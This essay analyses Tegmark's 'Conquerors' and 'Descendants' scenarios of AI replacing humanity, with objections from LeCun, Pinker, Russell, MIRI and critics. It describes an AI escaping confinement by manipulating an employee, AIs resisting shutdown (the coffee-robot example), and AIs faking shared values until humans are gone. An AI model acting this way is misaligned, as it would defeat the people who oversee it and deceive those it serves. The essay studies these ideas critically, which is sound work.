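# The "Descendants" and "Conquerors" scenarios in Max Tegmark's Life 3.0

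## What are the two scenarios, and what do they assume?

"Conquerors" and "Descendants" are two scenarios for the far future of artificial intelligence (AI) in *Life 3.0: Being Human in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a popular science book by the physicist Max Tegmark (2017). In both, humanity goes extinct and AI replaces it.

In Conquerors, one or more AIs take control of the world, conclude that people are a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources, and kill everyone. They probably use a method that nobody understands until it is too late.

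In Descendants, AIs also replace humanity, but they treat the last generations so well that people come to see the AIs as worthy heirs. Tegmark calls this a "graceful exit". The last humans feel about the AIs roughly as parents feel about a child who is smarter than them and will outlive them.

Tegmark is a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from new technology and now campaigns under the slogan "Fighting for a human future". He founded it in 2014 with four others, including his wife, Meia Chita-Tegmark, and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype. The book's title comes from its first chapter, which sorts life into three stages. Bacteria are Life 1.0, because evolution shapes both their bodies and their behaviour. Humans are Life 2.0, because they can rewrite their own "software"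 by learning but are mostly stuck with the bodies they have. Life 3.0 would design both its software and its body.

### What chapter 5 is for

The two scenarios appear in chapter 5, "Aftermath: The Next 10,000 Years", which follows a chapter on how machines might overtake people. Tegmark ends that earlier chapter by calling "what will happen?" the wrong question. It would be a fair one if a more advanced alien civilisation were on its way, because humans would then have little say. But people are building AI themselves, so he thinks they should ask what they want to happen. He opens chapter 5 with seven questions for the reader:

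1. Should there be superintelligence at all?
2. Should humans still exist, or should something replace them, or should they become cyborgs or uploads (minds running as software)?
3. Should humans or machines be in control?
4. Should AIs be conscious, meaning that they have subjective experience?
5. Should the aim be to maximise good experiences, to minimise suffering, or to let this sort itself out?
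6. Should life spread into the cosmos?
7. Should a future civilisation have a purpose that the reader sympathises with, or is it enough that its members seem content, however banal their goals?

Conquerors and Descendants have the same answers to the questions about superintelligence, human survival and control. In both, superintelligence exists, replaces humans and is in charge. Neither scenario settles whether the successors are conscious or whether their goals have any value. The scenarios differ most visibly in how the last humans are treated, which none of the seven questions covers.

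Tegmark assigns no probabilities to the scenarios. He writes that his list is not exhaustive and that many of the scenarios are thin on detail, and he says he chose them to span the main hopes and fears in the literature. In chapter 4, he defends considering extreme scenarios by arguing only that if people cannot convince themselves that an outcome is extremely unlikely, they need to understand it well enough to take precautions. The book is therefore not evidence that AI will probably kill or succeed us, and calling a scenario improbable does not refute him.

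Tegmark has since become less neutral. In October 2026, he described superintelligent AI as a new species, according to InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом* (2026), a Ukrainian report on an interview with him. He asked whether humans would remain masters of the Earth after its arrival and, if not, why they should agree to that.

### Where the two sit among the twelve

*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) briefly summarizes each of the twelve scenarios on FLI's website. At the end of chapter 5, Tegmark sorts them by what happens to humans and to superintelligence.

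| Outcome | How it comes about | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Humans and superintelligence coexist | People force the AI to | Enslaved god |
| | The AI wants to | Libertarian utopia, Benevolent dictator, Protector god, Zookeeper |
| Superintelligence does not arrive | An AI blocks it | Gatekeeper |
| | A surveillance state bans the research | 1984 |
| | People forget the technology | Reversion |
| | Nobody has an incentive to build it | Egalitarian utopia |
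| Humanity goes extinct | AI replaces it | Conquerors, Descendants |
| | Nothing replaces it | Self-destruction |

The sorting is a little rough. The Gatekeeper, for instance, is itself a superintelligence, one whose goal is to stop anyone from building another.

In the self-destruction scenario, humanity destroys itself before superintelligence exists, perhaps through nuclear war or an engineered disease. This is easy to mistake for an AI catastrophe because AI can play a part, though only as a fairly dumb weapon. Tegmark imagines two rival powers that each release billions of insect-sized drones programmed to spare only their own side. Unlike Conquerors and Descendants, this scenario leaves no successor to humanity, so there is no replacement to judge as a loss, a gain or some of each.

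### What both scenarios take for granted

Both scenarios rest on the same five premises, and Tegmark does much more work on some of them than on others.

Tegmark starts from the claim that people can build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and he argues for this premise at greater length than any other. He defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals, and AGI as the ability to accomplish any cognitive task at least as well as humans. A chess program is therefore intelligent but narrow. In chapter 2, he argues from physics that suitably arranged matter can remember, compute and learn, that a brain is one such arrangement, and that no known law forbids a better one.

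Chapter 3 cites the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain. Some of the image processing in a human retina would take a conventional computer about 10⁹ operations per second. The whole brain does perhaps 10⁴ times as much computation as a retina, which gives 10¹³ operations per second, about what a well-optimised $1,000 computer could manage in 2015. Simulating a brain in detail would take far more (typical estimates are nearer 10¹⁷), but AGI need not be a simulated brain. Tegmark concludes that there is no watertight argument that AGI will never be built, though there is no guarantee that it will be. About half the AI researchers at a conference FLI held in Puerto Rico in 2015 expected AGI by 2055. At a follow-up two years later, the median estimate was 2047.

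The scenarios also assume that AGI leads to superintelligence, which Tegmark defines as general intelligence far beyond human level. His main route from one to the other is an intelligence explosion, based on a 1965 argument by the British mathematician Irving Good. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that beats humans at every intellectual task also beats them at designing machines. It can therefore build a better machine, which can build a better one still. Tegmark calls this recursive self-improvement an "intelligence explosion" when it leads rapidly to superintelligence.

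Chapter 4 explains when the self-improvement loop would take off. Following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Tegmark says that the speed of progress depends on how much good work goes into improving the AI and how hard each improvement is. The amount of work grows slowly while humans do it, but it grows with the AI's own ability once the AI does most of it. If the difficulty stays roughly constant, the AI's ability I grows at a rate proportional to its current level (dI/dt = kI). This is exponential growth, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and I doubles every (ln 2)/k units of time.

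The intelligence explosion also requires that an hour of human-level work by the AGI cost less than a programmer's hourly wage. If that hour cost $1 million, the AGI's owners would keep paying human programmers to improve it. Tegmark leaves open the possibility that improvements get harder fast enough to slow the growth.

The only premise the two scenarios share is that superintelligence arrives. Neither needs the intelligence explosion to be fast. A takeoff lasting days would suit Conquerors, because a single AI could more easily seize the world before anyone could react. Descendants plays out over human generations and could equally follow decades of gradual progress.

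Both of these technical premises look stronger in late 2026 than they did in 2017. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report for the nonprofit evaluator METR, finds that public models are rapidly getting better at the kinds of work that go into AI research, and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure. But AGI means *any* cognitive task, and the models are weaker at work that calls for judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI is also already helping to improve AI, though the effect is still a long way short of Good's explosion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates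 that progress at the company was about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI doing research.

The next premise is that humans do not keep control. Tegmark argues for this mostly through a story. In the book's prelude, the Omega Team, a secretive group inside a company, builds an AI named Prometheus, keeps it off the internet, and uses it to take over the world. Chapter 4 retells the story with Prometheus escaping. The retelling is based on the argument, which he credits to Bostrom and Steve Omohundro among others, that an AI can pursue almost any goal better if it is free.

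Tegmark asks the reader to imagine being the last adult alive, locked in a cell by five-year-olds who want help making humanity flourish. Even an adult who shared that aim completely would try to get out, because the children's supervision slows everything down. The AI Prometheus escapes by impersonating the dead wife of a lonely night-shift employee, who then connects her old laptop to the system.

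The cell example gives good reason to expect an escape attempt, but much less reason to expect it to succeed. Tegmark admits that the Omega Team's security has glaring holes, and in Enslaved god, one of his chapter 5 scenarios, confinement holds. He therefore makes loss of control plausible but doesn't establish that it would happen. Humans could also lose control without an escape. In one variant he mentions, the Omega Team releases Prometheus on purpose, confident that its goals match their own. That handover would fit Descendants at least as well as a breakout does.

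Both scenarios also assume that the AI can do without people. Computers need electricity, spare parts and someone to fit them. An AI that killed everyone while humans still ran the power stations would not last long itself, and one that let humanity dwindle away would face the same problem more slowly. Tegmark describes how an AI might solve this more than he argues that it could. After its escape, Prometheus depends on people for a while, renting cloud computers and hiring staff through shell companies. Later it has self-contained, nuclear-powered robot factories hidden in uranium mines. InternetUA reports that he made the point more directly in the 2026 interview, saying that robots that outdid humans both mentally and physically could clear land, build factories and make more robots. This seems a reasonable extrapolation if superintelligence is as capable as he defines it to be, but it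 is a claim about mines, factories and supply chains as well as intelligence, and the case for AGI does not cover it.

Finally, both scenarios assume that no humans remain. Tegmark stipulates this, and it does not follow from the other assumptions, as his Zookeeper scenario shows. He introduces Zookeeper directly after Descendants, for readers who find it sad that nobody is left. In it, a superintelligence has all the power but still keeps some people around, much as humans keep pandas, because doing so takes very little of its resources. Humans could therefore survive alongside a self-sufficient superintelligence they do not control, so each of the two extinction scenarios needs something more to explain why no humans are left.

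### What each scenario adds

The Conquerors scenario also assumes that the AI has a reason to kill humans and the power to do it. Superintelligence alone would provide almost all of that power, and Tegmark compares humanity's position to that of elephants facing humans. He offers several possible reasons without choosing between them. The reason need not be sophisticated, because in his view a system's intelligence doesn't determine its goals. A superintelligence might eliminate people for a goal as trivial as making paper clips.

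Descendants assumes more than Conquerors does. The AIs must treat the last humans very well, even giving everyone a lovable robot child, and the humans must approve of their successors. The AIs must also appear to share human values, though Tegmark raises the possibility that they are pretending.

Tegmark lists motives for the conquerors' killing, but he assumes the descendants' kindness without explaining it. The obvious explanation, that people built the AIs to care about what humans care about, creates a puzzle because many humans care a good deal about there being more humans. An AI that had really taken on their values would need a reason for the human line to end.

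## How and why would the Conquerors eliminate humanity?

Tegmark says a conqueror AI's reasons for killing everyone might be too complicated for people to understand, but he also gives simple examples of how it might see people as a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources. People keep thousands of hydrogen bombs on hair-trigger alert and have repeated mishaps that could set them off, so even an AI with nothing against humans might consider them dangerous. It might object to how people run the planet, since they are causing what the journalist Elizabeth Kolbert calls the sixth extinction. Or it might expect so many humans to fight a takeover that leaving them alive isn't worth the risk.

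These motives assume different kinds of AI. Nuclear weapons and human resistance matter only to an AI that humans can hurt, and the sixth mass extinction matters only to an AI that cares about other species. An AI that is invulnerable and doesn't care about any living thing could still see people as a waste of resources, which is the motive Tegmark develops furthest.

Tegmark illustrates why people might not foresee the method by imagining elephants 100,000 years ago discussing whether the newly evolved humans might one day wipe them out. The elephants see no motive, since they don't threaten humans, and no means, since humans are much smaller and weaker. They could hardly guess that people would carve tusks into status symbols when plastic is cheaper and works better, or that they would destroy habitats, poison drinking water and fire metal bullets faster than sound.

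By Tegmark's count, humans have driven eight of eleven elephant species extinct and killed most of the animals in the other three. He thinks the world's governments could kill the remaining elephants fairly quickly if they all tried, and that a superintelligence could eliminate humanity even faster. When the gap in intelligence is large enough, he writes, "you get not a battle but a slaughter". He therefore dismisses films like *The Terminator*, where people fight the machines and win, because the machines in them aren't much smarter than humans.

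The elephant analogy is good evidence that a species can be helpless against a smarter one and not see it coming, but much weaker evidence that the smarter one will kill everybody. Tegmark's claim about speed assumes a decision to exterminate, which humans as a whole never made about elephants. People killed elephants for ivory or took their land, and three species survive, partly because other people want them to. Elephants also had no influence over what humans became, whereas people are building the AI.

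### How bad would it be?

Tegmark thinks that, from a cosmic perspective, killing 100% of humans would clearly be more than 10% worse than killing 90%. Humanity can recover if 10% survive, but extinction would also mean the loss of all the descendants who would otherwise have lived, perhaps for billions of years and on a vast number of planets. He adds that extinction might seem somewhat less horrible to people whose religion promises heaven and puts little weight on the far future.

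The philosopher Derek Parfit had already made this argument about nuclear war in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He believed the difference between the two wars was much bigger than the difference between peace and the first war, though he thought most people would say the opposite. His reason was that civilisation is only a few thousand years old, while the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years. If that whole possible history lasted a day, everything so far would have taken a fraction of a second.

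Parfit expected classical utilitarians to agree with him because of the lost happiness, and others because of the lost achievements in science, the arts and the struggle for a just world. Both reasons depend on nothing carrying on after humans, but in Conquerors the AIs do. If they were happy, or made discoveries and art, some of what Parfit feared losing might survive. If they had no experiences at all, nothing that classical utilitarians value would survive. Tegmark calls this outcome arguably the worst scenario imaginable, because he thinks conscious beings give the universe its meaning.

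Some people are so angry about how humans treat each other and other animals that they hope for a more deserving replacement. Tegmark compares them to Agent Smith, an AI in *The Matrix* who calls humanity a disease and machines the cure. Tegmark replies that a "fresh roll of the dice" needn't turn out better. Conquering a civilisation shows that the conqueror is more powerful, not that it is ethically superior. The conquerors might have sophisticated and worthy goals or pathetic ones.

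### Smart machines with silly goals

The paper clip maximizer is the standard example of a pathetic goal. Nick Bostrom introduced it in 2003, and Tegmark calls it deliberately silly. This superintelligence has nothing against humans, but it turns as many of the Earth's atoms as it can into paper clips, including the atoms in human bodies. It then spreads its factories into space.

Bostrom argued that an AI's intelligence doesn't determine its goals, an idea usually called the orthogonality thesis. Tegmark illustrates it with losing chess, a variant in which the aim is to lose. The computers that compete in losing-chess tournaments are about as smart as those that play to win. Humans may find wanting to lose stupid, but only because evolution gave them goals such as victory and survival, which an AI may lack.

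A second story, which Tegmark adapts from Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children*, starts with an alien radio message that contains a computer program. People run the program, which is a self-improving AI, and it takes over the world without anyone knowing its purpose. It covers the rocky planets and asteroids with factories and supercomputers, then encloses the Sun in a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures all of a star's energy, to power radio antennas the size of the Solar System. Humanity dies out, though the last people console themselves that the AI must be doing something magnificent. The antennas exist only to rebroadcast the message. Somebody created it as a sick joke billions of years ago, and it has been spreading like a computer virus ever since.

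In the radio story, unlike the paper clip example, the dying humans mistake impressive engineering for a sign of an impressive purpose. An AI would need energy, factories and computers for almost any large project, so watching it build them reveals very little about its ultimate goal.

Still, goal independence means only that a brilliant and indifferent AI could exist, not that people would build one. Hardly anyone would set out to build a paper clip maximizer.

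### Why a harmless goal could be dangerous

In chapter 7, Tegmark extends the concern from silly goals to nearly all goals. Drawing on a 2008 essay by Steve Omohundro and later work by Bostrom, he argues that very different final goals lead to the same subgoals. An AI with almost any aim will do better if it keeps running, gets more resources, improves its hardware and software, and understands the world better.

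Tegmark gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to save sheep from a wolf. The robot has a reason to protect itself, because it can't rescue any more sheep after running into a bomb. It has a reason to explore, because there is a shorter way to the pasture. Exploring also leads it to a potion that makes it faster and a gun that can shoot the wolf, which give it a reason to acquire things. The robot has these reasons even though nobody programmed it to value its own life or collect weapons.

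Tegmark writes that the real risk with AGI "isn't malice but competence". Even the goal of playing Go as well as possible would be alarming in a superintelligence, because the AI could always play a little better by turning more of the Solar System into a computer. An AI whose only aim was to minimise harm to humanity would resist shutdown, because it would expect people to harm each other more without it. Few goals avoid this kind of problem, though an AI that wanted only to destroy itself would be an exception.

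### The sceptics' objection

Sceptics accept that goals and intelligence are separate, and they find this reassuring. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate because the two went together in primate evolution. AI systems never went through natural selection, they argued, so they had no need to develop a survival instinct. They also cited female Asian elephants, which are very intelligent and live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies.

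The psychologist Steven Pinker had made much the same case in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018). He wrote that a designed AI could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for humans. He also called the paper clip story self-refuting, because it requires engineers clever enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. It also requires an AI that can rearrange matter but can't understand an instruction.

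Pinker's second complaint fails because a paper clip maximizer needn't misunderstand anybody. Tegmark separates learning people's goals from adopting them. He points out that you may know exactly what your least favourite politician wants and still not want it. Pinker's point about testing is stronger. But he also wrote that he knew of no projects to build AGI, and the leading AI companies now openly pursue it.

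Stuart Russell, who wrote the most widely used AI textbook, answered LeCun and Zador with the example of a robot that fetches coffee. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019) reproduces their exchange. Instrumental convergence means that different goals lead to the same subgoals. Russell's robot gets a reward only for delivering coffee. A human might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human.

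Suppose the reward is 1 and the chance of the human switching the robot off is p. The robot's expected reward is 1 − p if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button. Pressing the button is therefore better whenever p is above zero, even if the robot has no hatred, ambition or survival instinct.

Zador objected that attacking humans is dangerous, since they might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. If an attack has a chance q of preventing the robot from getting the coffee, pressing the button gives it a 1 − q chance of success, which is better only when q is smaller than p. The argument is therefore weak for an ordinary robot, which humans could easily defeat. It is much stronger for a superintelligence facing humans as helpless as Tegmark's elephants, because even a slight threat from them might outweigh the risk of removing them.

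Zador also pointed out that an all-powerful robot would have many other options, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid. That is a fair reply about human control, but Zador's objection still applies to the Conquerors scenario. An AI behind a force field has escaped human control and still has no reason to kill anyone, so self-preservation alone doesn't explain why it would eliminate humanity.

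LeCun relied mainly on safeguards. He said the robot's interest in survival ends once it has delivered the coffee, and that only very stupid designers would give a superintelligence an open-ended goal without limits. Russell replied that Facebook, LeCun's employer, had built its system to maximise clicks and later had to change the objective. LeCun took this as evidence that people can correct such mistakes. The example seems to support both of them, since Facebook's engineers chose the wrong goal but were able to change it.

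Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, thought the disagreement came down to whether people can give AIs the right goals. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell would not accept the remaining 0.1% risk to human survival.

### Would people build an indifferent AI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute forcefully restate the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They go beyond Tegmark's point that an indifferent superintelligence is possible and argue that current methods would produce one.

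Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, sets out the case for AI doom before criticising it. Engineers "grow" an AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, but they can't tell from those numbers how it will behave. Training it to succeed also trains it to act as if it has goals, as a chess engine acts as if it wants to win, but those goals may not be the ones its makers intended. Evolution favoured humans who survived and reproduced, and humans ended up craving ice cream. An AI that companies train to be helpful could likewise end up with strange goals that don't require people.

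MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) explains how an AI's indifference would become lethal. Humans need air, water, food and sunlight, all of which an AI could put to other uses. Even if it ignored people completely, its fast-multiplying factories could make the Earth too hot or polluted to live on within months. It would also have a reason to remove humans, because they could build a second superintelligence with different goals. This helps explain why the AI in Tegmark's account would bother about creatures as weak beside it as elephants are beside humans, since elephants couldn't build a rival to humanity. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at upward of 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

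A figure that high leaves almost no room for an AI that keeps a few humans around, as Tegmark's Zookeeper does. Sparing them would take so few of its resources that it would need to care about them only very slightly. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Resources for Chapter 5* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that an AI is unlikely to care about people even a small amount, but this is hard to be sure of. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), another review of the book, points out that today's most capable AIs learn from human writing, which carries human values. When they have acted against people's interests, the reasons have been easy to understand. Chatbots flatter their users, for instance, because it keeps people engaged. Evaluators have caught current AI systems deceiving them in tests, as MIRI notes, but that doesn't show that these systems would try to kill everyone if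 they could.

Kraus accepts that the danger may be real but argues that the case for near-certain doom depends on three things nobody knows: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would win, and what happens before superintelligence arrives. Engineers can pause an AI's training, run tests and make changes, which nobody could do with evolution. An AI trying to take over might struggle to steal its own code or start a pandemic if companies and laboratories tightened their security, and other AIs could watch it for signs of plotting.

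His third question is the most damaging for the book. In its central story, an AI called Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, yet its makers do no real safety testing and the world has no meaningful AI regulation. Kraus finds it implausible that people with AI this capable would take so few precautions. He also asks why there should be a sharp divide between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first one strong enough to kill everyone. Without that divide, people could use each generation of AI to help make the next one safer.

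Collier likewise thinks the book's certainty depends on a very fast jump to superintelligence, which it barely defends. Yudkowsky has replied that his argument doesn't need one. He may be right that AI could become unstoppable gradually, but a gradual rise would give people more chances to notice and respond, which makes odds of over 90% hard to justify.

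## How would the Descendants replace humanity, and is that really different?

Tegmark takes the idea of AI descendants from Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988). There, humans live off the machines' work for a while. Then the machines leave to seek their own fortunes, as grown children do, and "we, their aged parents, silently fade away". Moravec had already presented the idea in a 1987 essay. *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan* (Wright, 2026) quotes him looking forward to machines that would make us proud by calling themselves our descendants.

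Moravec's optimism depends on what he thinks humanity is. In organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec's Mind Children*, he says people inherit both genes and culture, the growing stock of knowledge they keep in brains, libraries and computers. Every year, machines do more of the work to maintain that culture. Once they can also repair, copy and improve themselves, culture can pass from one generation of machines to the next without human bodies.

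If culture is what matters about people, little is lost when the last human dies. In an interview archived by Elon University, the writer Charles Platt suggested to Moravec that hyperintelligent machines would bring about our demise. Moravec rejected the word, saying robots would no more make us extinct than a new generation of children makes its parents extinct. But children are human and can have human children, which is why a family outlives its members. Moravec was blunter in *Mind Children*, where he wrote of a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny" after losing an evolutionary race, a description that could equally fit the Conquerors scenario.

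Moravec also described a way for humans to join their successors. *No Loyalty to DNA* (Leithauser, 1989), a New Yorker review of his book, quotes a scene in which a robot surgeon replaces a patient's brain with software, one thin layer at a time. The patient stays awake and can press a button to compare each simulated layer with the original. In Tegmark's Descendants scenario, humans die without moving into machines, and their only links to the AIs are what they taught them and their feelings about them.

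The gentle ending has a precedent in Moravec's next book, *Robot*. In his synopsis, *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, he wrote that humans should "bow out" when they can no longer contribute, but could probably arrange a comfortable retirement first. With careful planning and maintenance, "tame" superintelligences would look after them for a time. The future would belong to "wild" ones unconstrained by humans.

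### The robot child and the shrinking population

The robot children in Tegmark's version have superb social skills. They learn from their human parents, adopt their values and make them feel proud and loved. A global one-child policy gradually phases humans out, and the last people believe they are the most fortunate generation that ever lived.

Tegmark adds that the policy may be unnecessary. If AIs end poverty and give everyone a full and inspiring life, birth rates might fall far enough on their own. Extinction could come much faster if entertainment became so good that hardly anyone wanted children. He mentions the Vites, people in his Egalitarian utopia scenario who love virtual reality so much that they have largely lost interest in using their bodies or reproducing. Elsewhere in chapter 5, he points to falling birth rates in Japan and Germany and says such a decline could end humanity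 in a few millennia.

A simple calculation illustrates the timescale, though it is not a forecast. If each couple has c children, each generation is c/2 times the size of the one before, so a starting population N becomes N × (c/2)ᵍ after g generations. The table starts from 8.2 billion people and assumes 30 years per generation.

| Generations | Years | One child per couple | 1.4 children per couple |
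|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 8 million | 232 million |
| 20 | 600 | 7,800 | 6.5 million |
| 33 | 990 | about 1 | 63,000 |
| 64 | 1,920 | none | about 1 |

The calculation treats the whole population as a single generation, although several generations are alive at once. It ignores chance, which matters a great deal when only a few hundred people remain, and the difficulty those people would have finding partners. It also ignores medicine, although an AI that could greatly extend human life would prolong the decline, perhaps by thousands of years.

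The most serious omission is that people differ in how many children they want. Suppose couples in a community of 100,000 people have three children each in every generation. The community grows by half each generation and passes 8.2 billion in 28 generations, or 840 years, well before the 1.4-child majority has died out. Falling birth rates would therefore cause extinction only if every group stayed below replacement for centuries. That seems unlikely without some pressure, so the one-child policy is probably less redundant than Tegmark suggests.

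Tegmark doesn't say who would enforce the policy. It would have to last about a thousand years and bind people who wanted larger families, so it wouldn't be voluntary. He mentions a much nastier version when discussing Marshall Brain's novel *Manna*, in which birth control medication in the water supply keeps unemployed Americans from having children. A secret drug, an open law and free choice would all shrink the population at the same rate if they led to the same number of births.

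### Three objections to machine heirs

Tegmark expects some religious readers to say that AIs can't be our descendants because they have no souls. No experiment could detect a missing soul, so evidence about how the AIs behave won't answer this objection. Others may object to making conscious machines at all because it would be playing God, a complaint people have also made about human cloning. That objection applies to any conscious AI, including one that lives peacefully beside humans forever.

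He also worries about families who raise a human baby and a robot baby together. Both are equally cute at first, but the robot soon surpasses the human child, who is treated like a family puppy, never taken seriously and kept on a leash for life. If every human accepts a robot child, nearly every human child born after the first generation will grow up beside a superior sibling. That makes it harder to believe that these people would feel luckier than anyone before them, as the scenario supposes.

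The objection with the highest stakes is that AIs might not be conscious. In chapter 5, Tegmark discusses this under "the zombie solution", a proposal to build only AIs that have no experiences, so that people can put them to work without making anyone suffer. The danger is that such an AI might one day replace humanity and leave the universe without the experience that, in his view, gives it meaning. He argues that galaxies are beautiful only because somebody sees them, and he concludes in chapter 8 that our first goal for the future should be to keep consciousness in existence. By that standard, the Descendants scenario would be a disaster if the robots were unconscious, even if they gave humanity a loving farewell.

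Tegmark doesn't think that machines have to be unconscious. He believes consciousness is how information feels when a system processes it in certain ways, so the pattern matters and the material doesn't. He proposes four necessary conditions:

- The system can store a lot of information.
- It can process a lot of information.
- It is largely independent of the rest of the world.
- Its own parts are not nearly independent of each other.

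A robot child might meet all four, but he doesn't claim that meeting them would be enough.

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi has made the last condition precise with a quantity called Φ (phi), which measures how far a system is from being divisible into independent parts. If the future of each part depends only on its own past, Φ is zero. Tononi argues that ordinary computers have very low Φ because of how their circuits connect, and that a computer that perfectly simulated your brain would therefore talk exactly as you do but feel nothing.

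The philosopher David Chalmers and the AI researcher Murray Shanahan object with a thought experiment much like Moravec's surgery, in which digital parts that work identically gradually replace your neurons. Your behaviour can't change, so if half of your visual experience disappeared along the way, you would be unable to mention it. This strange result counts against Tononi but doesn't prove him wrong. Moravec hardly argued the point. Leithauser noticed that *Mind Children* introduces a robot's "pleasure" and "pain" in quotation marks, as names for messages about success and danger, then drops the quotation marks as if robots and people felt the same thing.

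More recent work hasn't settled the matter. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues, in *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), propose checking AI systems for features that scientific theories link to consciousness. The results can make it more or less likely that a system is conscious, but can't confirm it. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), argues that consciousness may depend on being alive, in which case computation alone would never produce it. Human parents would struggle to tell whether a robot was conscious, since one built to be lovable would seem conscious to them whether or not it was.

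### Are the two scenarios nearly the same?

Tegmark's strongest criticism is that Descendants and Conquerors are "remarkably similar in the grand scheme of things". He says that over the billions of years ahead, the two scenarios differ only in how the last humans are treated, meaning how happy they are and what they believe will happen after they are gone.

Tegmark gives three reasons to doubt that the happy humans would be right. First, the robot children might only pretend to share human values, and put off making paper clips until everyone has died happy. In a sense they would be deceiving people from the start, because they would have to slow themselves down greatly to hold a conversation. Second, human affection is easy to manipulate. A superhuman AI with almost any goal could make people like it, as the robot does in the film *Ex Machina*. Third, nobody could enforce the AIs' promises,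 and he compares the handover to writing a will that no human will be around to carry out.

These are good reasons to think people couldn't tell which future they were getting, but they don't show that the futures would be the same. How humanity ends and what its successors do afterwards are separate questions, which gives four possible combinations.

| | Banal goals | Worthy goals |
|---|---|---|
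| **Violent exit** | The AIs kill everyone and make paper clips. | The AIs kill everyone, then build a civilisation that humans would have admired. |
| **Gentle exit** | The AIs comfort the last humans, then make paper clips. | The AIs comfort the last humans, then build the future they promised. |

Tegmark allows for conquerors with worthy values and conquerors without them, though it is hard to call an AI's values worthy if they permitted it to murder billions of people. His claim holds if the successors will do the same things either way, because a gentle exit then changes only the final chapter of human history. It fails if the successors' values differ. Two equally peaceful extinctions could lead to a universe full of paper clips or one full of art, friendship and discovery, and over billions of years that difference would outweigh everything else.

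Even within a column, "only" is a strange word for the difference between killing eight billion people and letting them live out happy lives. That difference is small on the scale of cosmic history, but not to the people involved or to anyone who thinks murder is wrong regardless of what happens a billion years later.

If nobody knows the successors' goals, it matters whether gentle treatment is evidence of good ones. Suppose that half of all possible AIs have worthy goals and are always gentle, while the other half have banal goals and fake gentleness with probability f. Given gentle treatment, the chance that the AIs have worthy goals is 1/(1 + f). If only a tenth of the banal AIs would fake it, the chance rises from 50% to about 91%. If all of them would, it stays at 50%, and gentle treatment is no evidence of worthy goals. Tegmark's argument holds only if f is close to 1.

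An AI that wanted paper clips could have good reason to fake kindness for a thousand years before making them. If it had a billion years of production ahead of it, the wait would use up only a millionth of that time, so it would gain by waiting if the deception improved its chance of success by more than about one in a million. Faking would therefore make sense for almost any AI that humans had some hope of stopping. It would make much less sense for one as dominant as Tegmark's conquerors, which could kill everyone at no risk. Kindness from an AI like that would be better evidence that it cared about people, though it could be fond of the last humans and still want something pointless after they were gone.

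People wouldn't have to guess if they could check an AI's values directly. Researchers can now read some of what happens inside AI models and test how the models behave, but no method can yet establish what one ultimately values. Checking once wouldn't be enough either, because the values would have to last through a very long period in which the AIs kept redesigning themselves with no humans to object.

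Moravec, who invented the Descendants idea, has become more doubtful that the handover would be peaceful. According to Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese article on an interview he gave that year, he formed his picture of a peaceful handover when he expected people to program every detail of a robot's motives. Modern neural networks learn from data instead, and he thinks the ways they get around restrictions show that such control won't work very well. He still expects humans to make way for them. He had also long accepted that robots might evolve in space, come back and destroy the few humans left, which would be a Conquerors ending.

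### Would the last humans have agreed to it?

If the AIs were lying, the last humans' approval would be worth very little. A patient who agrees to an operation because the surgeon lied about it hasn't consented to the one performed. Likewise, people who welcomed heirs with human values would not have agreed to hand the universe to a paper clip maximizer. Their happiness would still be real, which is a point in favour of the gentle exit, but it wouldn't show that they would have accepted the truth.

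Honest AIs could raise a similar problem. The robot children's makers would have designed them to be loved, and people find it hard to judge someone they love impartially. *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans* (Hughes, 2026) applies to machine minds an argument that the bioethicist Nick Agar made in 2010 against radically enhanced humans. The argument is that beings far beyond our understanding would threaten our autonomy even if they meant well, because we would still live under their power. People in that position could agree to what the AIs proposed but might not be able to refuse it.

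The first generation also could not agree on behalf of the people born later, who would inherit its decision. If each couple had one child, about 8.2 billion more people would be born during the decline, as many as are alive now. At 1.4 children per couple, the figure would be about 19 billion.

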